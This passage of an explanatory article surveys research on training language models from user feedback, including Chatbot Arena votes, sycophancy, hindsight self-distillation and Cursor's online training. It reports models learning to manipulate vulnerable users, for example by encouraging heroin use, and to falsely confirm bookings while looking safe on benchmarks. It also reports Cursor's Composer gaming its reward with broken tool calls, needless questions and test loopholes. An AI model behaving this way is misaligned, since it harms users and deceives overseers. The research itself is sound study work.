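| MMLU (knowledge across academic subjects) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
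| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

These deficits cannot be attributed to public users, because version 7 had learned mostly from annotators and internal testers. The comparison is also between a model specialized for social chat and a general one. Most scores held steady or rose between versions 2 and 7, with MBPP the main exception, so repeated tuning for engagement did not steadily reduce the model's abilities. However, the published gains in engagement after launch are not accompanied by such scores, and nothing here suggests that tuning for engagement improved the model's mathematics or programming.

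Some skills did improve, but by a different route. Users who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English. The team collected these failures from live traffic, built training examples from them, and gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English. On a hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The model also got better at following the instructions that define a character. Annotators marked violations and rewrote the replies, and the violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Deployment helped by showing the developers where the model failed. People who could recognize a good reply then supplied the correction, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't contain.

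Taste in conversation may also be hard to accumulate. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' favourite 72.5% of the time in September's batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2% of the time in October's. When annotators chatted with the characters live, its accuracy on October's batch was 50.3%, about the same as chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored its accuracy without loss on the old ones, so the reward model kept what it had learned. But what it had learned from September's replies helped it little in judging October's, whereas a test of whether a program runs doesn't become outdated in this way.

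### When users can be gamed

Training on hearts and thumbs-ups mostly made Meta's models bubbly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse the outcome can be when users reward something harmful. They used other language models to simulate the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chat model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is how companies receive thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

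They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and used four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful urge and rated the model well if it gave that support.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed. The model could see the error message and the user could not.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and felt good afterwards if they did it.
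- In political chats, users liked to hear their own views back.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging a recovering addict to take heroin before a stressful evening and telling a transplant patient that skipping a dose of medication would probably do no harm. It also falsely told users that it had booked tables for them. The booking case is the clearest example of feedback from users who can't see the outcome, because they will respond positively to a false confirmation if they don't know it is false. When the researchers let the models write out private reasoning, much of it appeared to justify whatever training had rewarded.

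A model can learn to give harmful replies to vulnerable users even when most users are sensible. Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting by making only 2% of users gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model could see notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage harm in the gameable 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

A majority of users who aren't gameable gives little protection if the model can tell users apart. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouraging a bad habit gains one point from a gameable user and loses one from anybody else. A model that cannot tell users apart loses 0.96 points per conversation on average if it encourages them all, so training will push it to stop. A model that can tell them apart gains 0.02 points on average by encouraging only the 2%, and loses no points from the others. Pooling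 feedback from many people therefore evens out their tastes only if the model has to treat them all alike. In follow-up tests with half the users gameable, the model could also learn to identify them from slight differences in their opening messages, though sometimes less reliably.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing standard safety examples into every round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and they tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was best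 overall. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring, the model said they could be and that a shorter film might be a better start.

Public tests often missed the damage. Even when every simulated user was gameable, training often did not change the scores for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. To find the damage, a developer would have to read what the model says to the kinds of users it trained on.

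The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users gameable, so the experiment does not measure how many real people would reward such replies. The starting model was also small by current standards. The experiment does show that a model can learn to give such replies even when few users reward them, and that safety training, whether done beforehand or added during the process, does not reliably prevent this.

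### Votes from the people who asked

Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects a slightly richer signal. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, and developers compete for places on a leaderboard based on the votes. In April 2025 researchers tested how much a model gains from training on the site's data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere three times with the same training budget, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena conversations. The rest came from a general mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and code examples.

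They tested the resulting models on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions drawn from the same site. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. This looks like a gain in pleasing a particular audience without a gain in skill. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the questions, because people on the site ask similar things month after month. For example, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

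The MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they look, however. The researchers trained each mixture only once, and the score fell and then partly recovered as the share of Arena data grew, so the small differences may be due to chance. Fine-tuning on conversations would add little academic knowledge anyway. ArenaHard contains real problems, and some of the extra wins may have come from better solutions. Held-out programming tasks with tests would have helped show whether the gains came from skill or style.

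*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such votes favour replies that agree with the user. For each conversation in which the user made a claim, a judge model assessed whether the claim was sound and how far each reply agreed with it. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, both replies agreed with the user equally. Two datasets from paid or recruited raters had gaps of 10.6 and 1.5 points.

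Much of that preference is harmless, since a reply that agrees with a correct fact should win. The gap was 14.2 points when an Arena user stated a correct fact, but 23.4 points when the user made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, such as a bad excuse for their own conduct. For the same kind of unsound claim, the gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where paid workers rated replies as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where people in five countries compared replies for a study of diverse values. This pattern fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters are more lenient toward flattery when the question is their own, but the comparison isn't a controlled test because the datasets differ in their questions as well as their raters.

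Arena voters therefore have a modest general preference for agreement, and a strong one on the subjects where they most want to be in the right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the votes, so they did not measure how much of this preference a successor would learn.

### Where sycophancy first appears

Several studies from late 2026 complicate the idea that models flatter people because people reward flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at every training stage of three small models. The models' makers publish the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. SycEval counts how often a model drops a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. The opinion test counts how often it sides with a view the user has just expressed. ELEPHANT checks whether replies to requests for personal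 advice protect the user's self-image.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
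| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In every row, the model scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning alone as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

The 92% figure slightly understates how much preference training adds to the tilt towards the user. It is a share of the whole score, but a model with no tilt would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Measured from 50%, 83% of Tülu 3's later tilt was already present after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3 accounts for three of the four increases and SmolLM3 for none, so the effect of preference training evidently depends on the recipe.

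Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each set of training examples evokes it. In all three model families, the preferred answers evoked it more than the rejected ones, so the preference data pushed towards agreement. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, which evoked the pattern about as strongly on average. The four datasets that evoked it most strongly in each family all came from that stage.

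Using checkable rewards did not prevent scores on the opinion test from rising either. After preference training, OLMo 3 went through a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and its score rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. That is a larger increase than preference training caused in any of the nine comparisons.

How readily a model gives in depends heavily on how a tester challenges it, so results from different tests can seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found high SycEval scores for pretrained models, while the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues tested mostly held firm when a user objected. Both studies tested the pretrained Llama 3.1 from which Tülu 3 descends. It dropped a correct answer in 59% of cases under SycEval, whose rebuttals go on to offer reasons and citations. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, it did so in at most about 20% of cases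 when the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, but it switched about half the time when the user named a different answer.

Both studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in and OLMo models more likely to give in, although they tested different generations of OLMo.

Yao and colleagues warn that counting changed answers can mislead. They separately measured how far a suggested answer shifted a model's probabilities and how large a lead the model's own answer had at the start. Later training multiplied that lead by two to twenty, so trained models changed their answers less often when the suggestion came with the question, even though it shifted their probabilities just as much. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore have become more certain without becoming less deferential. Greater certainty also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

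Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of unwarranted agreement in the instructions that developers write for automated judges. They chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, and had a model turn each into a grading guide. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model against each guide and against its opposite, without any user ratings. The guides that emphasized the value led to unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The rate was higher with the emphasizing guide for all 20 values, whereas the direction of the difference varied among 20 randomly chosen values.

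### What open models can show about live ratings

These results show that a model can become sycophantic without training on user approval. It can acquire most of the habit from example conversations, or from a judge whose instructions don't distinguish kindness from agreement. A released chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't prove that its developer trained on thumbs-ups.

They provide much less evidence about what happens when a developer adds live ratings to the training of a model that already has the habit. The open models went through preference training once, on fixed datasets assembled by their makers. A company with a chat product can collect new ratings on each version, from the people who asked the questions, and train on them again. Knowing where a trait first appears also doesn't establish what strengthens it. If a model already tends to agree with users after supervised fine-tuning,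 later training on their approval has more of that tendency to amplify. GPT-4o had been through all the usual training stages and several updates before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

The comparison by Han and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of live approval itself, because their three models differed only in the weight on hearts. Tone shifted more as that weight increased. The comparison doesn't show a rise in agreement with false claims, but they did not set out to measure that. Human approval also influenced the example conversations in the open recipes, because other companies' models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of them.

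The results from open models are even harder to apply to products with memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user in front of a question, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The tests of open models at successive training stages included no such profile. On a product with memory, users rate replies that a profile has already made more likely to agree with them, and the next model learns from those ratings.

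## What users write after an answer

A thumbs-down shows only that an answer failed, while a typed reply can also show where it failed and what the user wanted instead. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this extra information helps. They took a strong model's answers to difficult coding, mathematics and logic questions and had another model plant one error in each. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts was changed to delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without a comment from a simulated user. The table gives the share of errors they fixed.

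| Comment the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong", with no details | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A reply of just "wrong" is about as informative as a thumbs-down, and it gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. Full corrections helped more partly because a user who supplies the fix has done some of the model's work, but naming the problem without solving it also helped more than "wrong" did.

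*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with feedback on the last answer, and in 4.8% the user repeated the request without adding feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

Praise is also less trustworthy than complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on typed praise therefore risks sycophancy much as training on thumbs-ups does, and Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints instead.

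### Rereading the answer in hindsight

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model given extra information. Some researchers also propose self-distillation as a way for models to learn on the job. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message as the extra information.

The model computes the probability of each word in the logged answer twice, the second time with the user's next message added and an instruction to treat it as guidance. The training signal for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first:

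Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, yᵢ is the i-th word of the answer, o is the user's next message, and π is the probability the model assigns. The signal is positive for words that became more likely and negative for those that became less likely.

Consider the user who asked for only YES or NO and complained about the answer "YES, water is wet." Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% originally and 5% with the complaint in its context. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training pushes strongly against continuing after "YES". If the probability of "YES" rose from 90% to 95%, its signal is only about +0.05, and training barely changes it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

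Averaged over many answers, these updates move the model's ordinary probabilities towards those it assigns once it has the user's reply. The successor should then answer as if it had already received the complaint.

The instruction to use the message as guidance matters because people complain about chatty answers, so a model that only worked out which answer probably came before the complaint would make the chatty one more likely. The method works only if the model understands the complaint as a request and knows how to comply, so a user's message can teach the model only what it can work out after reading that message.

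Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer, and the formula produces almost no signal from them. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the second message barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the signals were close to zero. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative signals.

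### Results on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on the same 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen because users had reacted to the answers. These conversations contained about 50,000 pairs of answer and follow-up. Judge models score the answers on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, while programs check those on IFEval (instructions about form) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning).

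| Model | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard: hard prompts | ArenaHard: creative writing | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

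The largest gains are in judges' preferences, and the gains on checked results are small. Qwen3-8B passed six more of IFEval's 541 prompts, which could easily be chance. It also answered roughly 96 more of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions correctly. That gain is harder to dismiss, but the model's scores hardly moved on three other tests of truthfulness and common sense. Qwen3-4B's drop on the hard mathematics and coding prompts may not reflect lost skill, because a judge model scores those answers too.

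Overall, the training seems to have changed how the models respond to requests more than what they can do. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four models, is the only one that gained noticeably in every column. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to interpret follow-ups reliably before it can learn from them, which would explain why the smaller Qwen model made a trade-off and the larger one did not.

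Selecting conversations that contained feedback also helped. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations still raised its AlpacaEval score, to 50.7, but lowered its hard-prompt score from 14.0 to 13.4 and left its MMLU-Pro score unchanged.

The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. In a control experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score to 51.2, so the models' improvement came from the users' reactions and not from copying the answers.

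Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the gains in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. When they ran the method on 15,000 real interactions as a comparison for their own, all four of Qwen3-8B's scores fell, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. They kept the original learning rate and number of passes through the data, but trained a small add-on set of weights and used a different selection of WildChat conversations. The gains evidently depend on such choices.

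### Whether hindsight teaches a skill

The same learning method has had a stricter test on tasks with checkable results, where the extra information is an error message or a correct solution instead of a user's reply. Its inventors had reported better programming results than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training.

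| Change on unseen programming problems | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning on pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on the problems it had trained on, so the model learned a great deal that did not carry over to other problems. The result was similar for science questions. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry by self-distillation raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average in the other areas tested by 16.6 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the chemistry score less, to 68.9%, and scores in the other areas rose slightly.

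This is a problem for the idea that richer feedback must teach more. A solution contains far more information than a pass or fail, but most of it concerns one problem. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point to another cause, which they found in mathematics. The teacher has seen the answer, so it reasons briefly and without expressing doubt, and the student learns to do the same. Expressing doubt helps a model notice mistakes and change its approach on unfamiliar problems, so this change in style damaged the student's reasoning, and performance dropped by up to 40%.

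Feedback that identifies the mistake seems to work better than a finished solution. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), Kara and Ersoy trained a model on another model's step-by-step critiques of its reasoning. The model scored 16.11 points higher than with a right-or-wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than when the hindsight version saw a reference solution. The critiques changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had gone wrong, much as the complaint about "YES, water is wet" does.

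Jin and colleagues tested feedback closer to what a user might write. They started from 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps. A simulated user told the model which step seemed to contain an error, but not how to fix it. The model rewrote its solution, and the researchers then trained it to favour the rewrite over the original. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the gain extended from mathematics to science questions.

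That is a gain in skill on held-out tasks, and the best evidence so far that comments like a user's can produce one. But the comments had to locate the error correctly, which many people who ask for help with a mathematics problem could not do. Jin and colleagues also compared the trained model only with the original, so the hints may have added little beyond the benefit of a second attempt. In their experiments on real chats, which did separate the two effects, training on rewrites that ignored the user's feedback raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.9 to 34.7, and using the feedback raised it only slightly further, to 35.2.

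### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic view of real feedback. They collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users. These are the scores for answers from WildChat:

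| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers, complaint ignored | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

GPT-4o-mini is a better model than either of the two it taught, so much of the improvement over the first row comes from imitating it. The difference between the other two rows shows that the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. With conversations from a second collection, the complaints again worsened both models' results on WildBench, and on MT-Bench they improved only Vicuna's.

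One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants. A model trained to address complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow an explicit request less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that model judges often fail to favor revisions that fix the issues users raised. They gathered 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations and asked models to revise the original answers with and without that feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the issues without the feedback and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of each answer, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. When only the revision written with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge picked it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

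They found two reasons for this. Feedback led to more substantive changes, while revisions without it more often improved tone and layout, which the judge favored. Models are also worse at recognizing a correction they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers with planted errors, it picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided and 72.2% when it needed feedback to do so.

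These figures rely on an automatic check of whether each revision did what the feedback asked. Human annotators agreed with the check well on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but kappa was only 0.24 on real feedback. The rises from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are therefore rough estimates.

The weak agreement also undermines the finding about judges on real conversations, because the same check decided which revisions counted as corrected. The judge may have been right in some cases where it appeared to be wrong. The results for planted errors are more reliable. The judge picked the corrected answer in 81% of those cases for Qwen3-8B's revisions but only 55% for Gemini 3 Flash's, where the remaining errors were harder to spot.

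Part of the disagreement may also arise because the comparing judge did not see the feedback. If a user wanted something that the original question did not mention, a judge that reads only the question has no reason to give credit for it. Liu and colleagues found that a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in view to the one written without it 48% of the time when the model could read the complaint, and 19% of the time when it could not.

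The two papers also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models feedback on an answer and tested whether the models could repair that answer, without changing any weights. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but did not test this. Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions. Both papers can be right, since a comment may help a model a lot in repairing one answer but help little with new questions.

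Weak judges are a problem for developers because the same kind of model often filters the training data. Jin and colleagues found that training on unfiltered user feedback brought gains of only about 3 points, compared with around 20 when reward models filtered it. They attribute the difference to noise in the feedback. But a filter that scores polish highly and misses corrections would also produce large gains on tests scored by a similar judge, while discarding some of what the model could have learned from users. Feedback about a mistake can then end up changing mostly the successor's style.

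### Corrections for everyone and wishes of one person

A user's comment can improve answers for other users only if it applies to them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person who asks may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which real feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%. The revision experiment on real conversations used only the feedback the model accepted, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

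Li and colleagues classify feedback more finely, because one message can mix several kinds. They had the model they were about to train split each follow-up into parts and sort them into three groups. A "Fix" is something that every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is a compatible extra that a valid answer could leave out, such as an analogy from cooking. A "Null" contains nothing reliable to learn about the original request, often because the user has moved on to a new one. When Qwen3-8B sorted real conversations, 19.4% of the parts were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Nulls.

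Excluding Nulls, about 31% of the usable parts were Fixes. That is lower than 47.9%, but the definition of a Fix is stricter: it covers only what the original request required.

They then trained on each group differently. For Fixes, they used the hindsight method with only the necessary corrections in view, plus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For Specs, they trained a second component that reads the request and the draft answer and decides whether an optional refinement is worth making. They discarded the Nulls. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five runs:

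| Feedback used in training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| Whole messages, unsorted | 41.8 | 79.8 | 60.5 |
| Fixes only | 47.0 | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Fixes and Specs, separately | 47.7 | 86.4 | 62.2 |

Sorting the feedback turned a loss into a gain. A second model, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, showed the same pattern. Much of the feedback that looks like noise may therefore be sound for one person or request, and harmful only when a developer applies it to everybody.

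MMLU-Pro scores did not improve even with the sorted feedback. Li and colleagues point out that the conversations contained few tasks like those on the test. But over a fifth of the tasks involved writing code, and the researchers ran no programming benchmark on the models trained on these conversations, so the scores would not show whether the corrections taught those models to program better.

They also found that only 50.4% of real users' first comments were relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97.0% of a simulated user's comments in a benchmark. Experiments with simulated users, including the one in which Jin and colleagues improved reasoning, therefore probably overstate what the same number of real comments would achieve.

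Personal preferences, by contrast, are easy to teach. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked brief, casual, beginner-level answers and updated Qwen3-4B after each batch of replies. A judge that looked only at style preferred the updated model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Training the same model on 14,000 conversations, however, barely changed its score on MMLU-Pro.

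Pooling such wishes across users cancels some of them out. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. Half wanted full, informative answers and 36% wanted short ones. They agreed more on tone, as 84.5% preferred a serious, professional manner and 4.9% a casual one. Training on these users' comments would probably make a model more formal, whereas training on heart reactions made Meta's model more cheerful. How feedback shifts a model's style depends on who uses the product and how they express approval.

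Users can also steer a model on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish an honest correction from repeated pressure to mislead or break a rule, because a model that understands either one will shift towards it. They suggest adding written principles to the instruction the model receives when it rereads its answer, so that it weighs the user's message against them before learning from it.

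## Signals from finished work by agents

Programmers give feedback to an AI code editor without writing comments, because the editor records which suggestions they keep. Cursor used these records to train the model behind Tab, a feature that predicts and displays a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

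Conditions favour learning a skill from feedback on short code suggestions, because programmers usually know what they were about to type and can judge a suggestion at a glance. But they accept it before running it, so acceptance shows that the suggestion matched their intention, not whether the code works.

Suggestions that users reject are distracting, so Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when it had little chance of being right. GitHub's Copilot handled this with a separate filter in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot stayed silent if the score was below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the model's reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance,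 showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and showing nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

This method assumes that the suggestions came from the model being trained. After an update, the suggestions already collected are from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions before updating again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

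Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before (an invented figure), they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

Withholding bad suggestions could by itself explain nearly all of the rise in Tab's acceptance rate. If the new model had withheld 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, and changed nothing else, the rate would have risen by 27%. No model can identify bad suggestions that perfectly, so some of the remaining suggestions probably improved. Judging when to withhold a suggestion is still a skill, much like judging when to answer "I don't know", and it requires a good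 estimate of what the programmer will do next. But these figures are weak evidence that Tab became better at writing code.

### Updating Composer every five hours

Composer is an agent that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader and a terminal. Cursor trains it mostly on simulated tasks. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, so Jackson and colleagues added training on real users' reactions.

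In March 2026, Cursor described a five-hour cycle in which it collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of its model and uses users' reactions to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if the results show no serious decline.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains. If 70% of edits had stayed before, a 2.28% rise would make it 71.6%.

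A kept edit is stronger evidence than a thumbs-up because the programmer may have run the code before keeping it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears a week later is usually too late to affect the reward. The two user measures also resemble what the training rewards, so a rise in them shows that the training worked as intended. A rise on held-out tasks would be better evidence of skill. Jackson and colleagues used such tasks to catch regressions but did not report scores from before and after live training.

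Feedback will probably become less frequent and more reliable as agents take on longer jobs, because a user who returns after several hours will judge a complete result rather than a single edit.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first was to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since Cursor initially discarded any example that contained one. This can happen because each failure on a hard task makes an ordinary attempt less likely next time. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

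The second was asking needless clarifying questions, which carried no penalty. Suppose an edit earned one point if the user kept it and lost one if the user undid it. A model with a 40% chance of success would lose 0.2 points on average by editing and none by asking. Jackson and colleagues report that this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, so they had to change the reward.

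Tab's reward also gives zero for holding back, but Cursor chose the point at which holding back becomes the better option for Tab. It had not meant to set such a point for Composer.

The share of edits that persist would not have revealed this fault. That share might even have risen, because a model that edits only when it is nearly certain will have a larger share of its edits kept.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for models to game live training than a simulation. A simulation records a higher score when a model games it, but real users with work to do will complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This works only for failures that users notice, so it would not have helped with the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where users were pleased because they couldn't see the error.

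Automated checks also have loopholes. In some of Composer 2.5's simulated training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase, and the model had to reimplement it and pass the original tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two workarounds the model found during training on simulated tasks. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. Rewarding the model for passing such tests trains it to search for leftover information as well as to program.

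### Where Composer's ability came from

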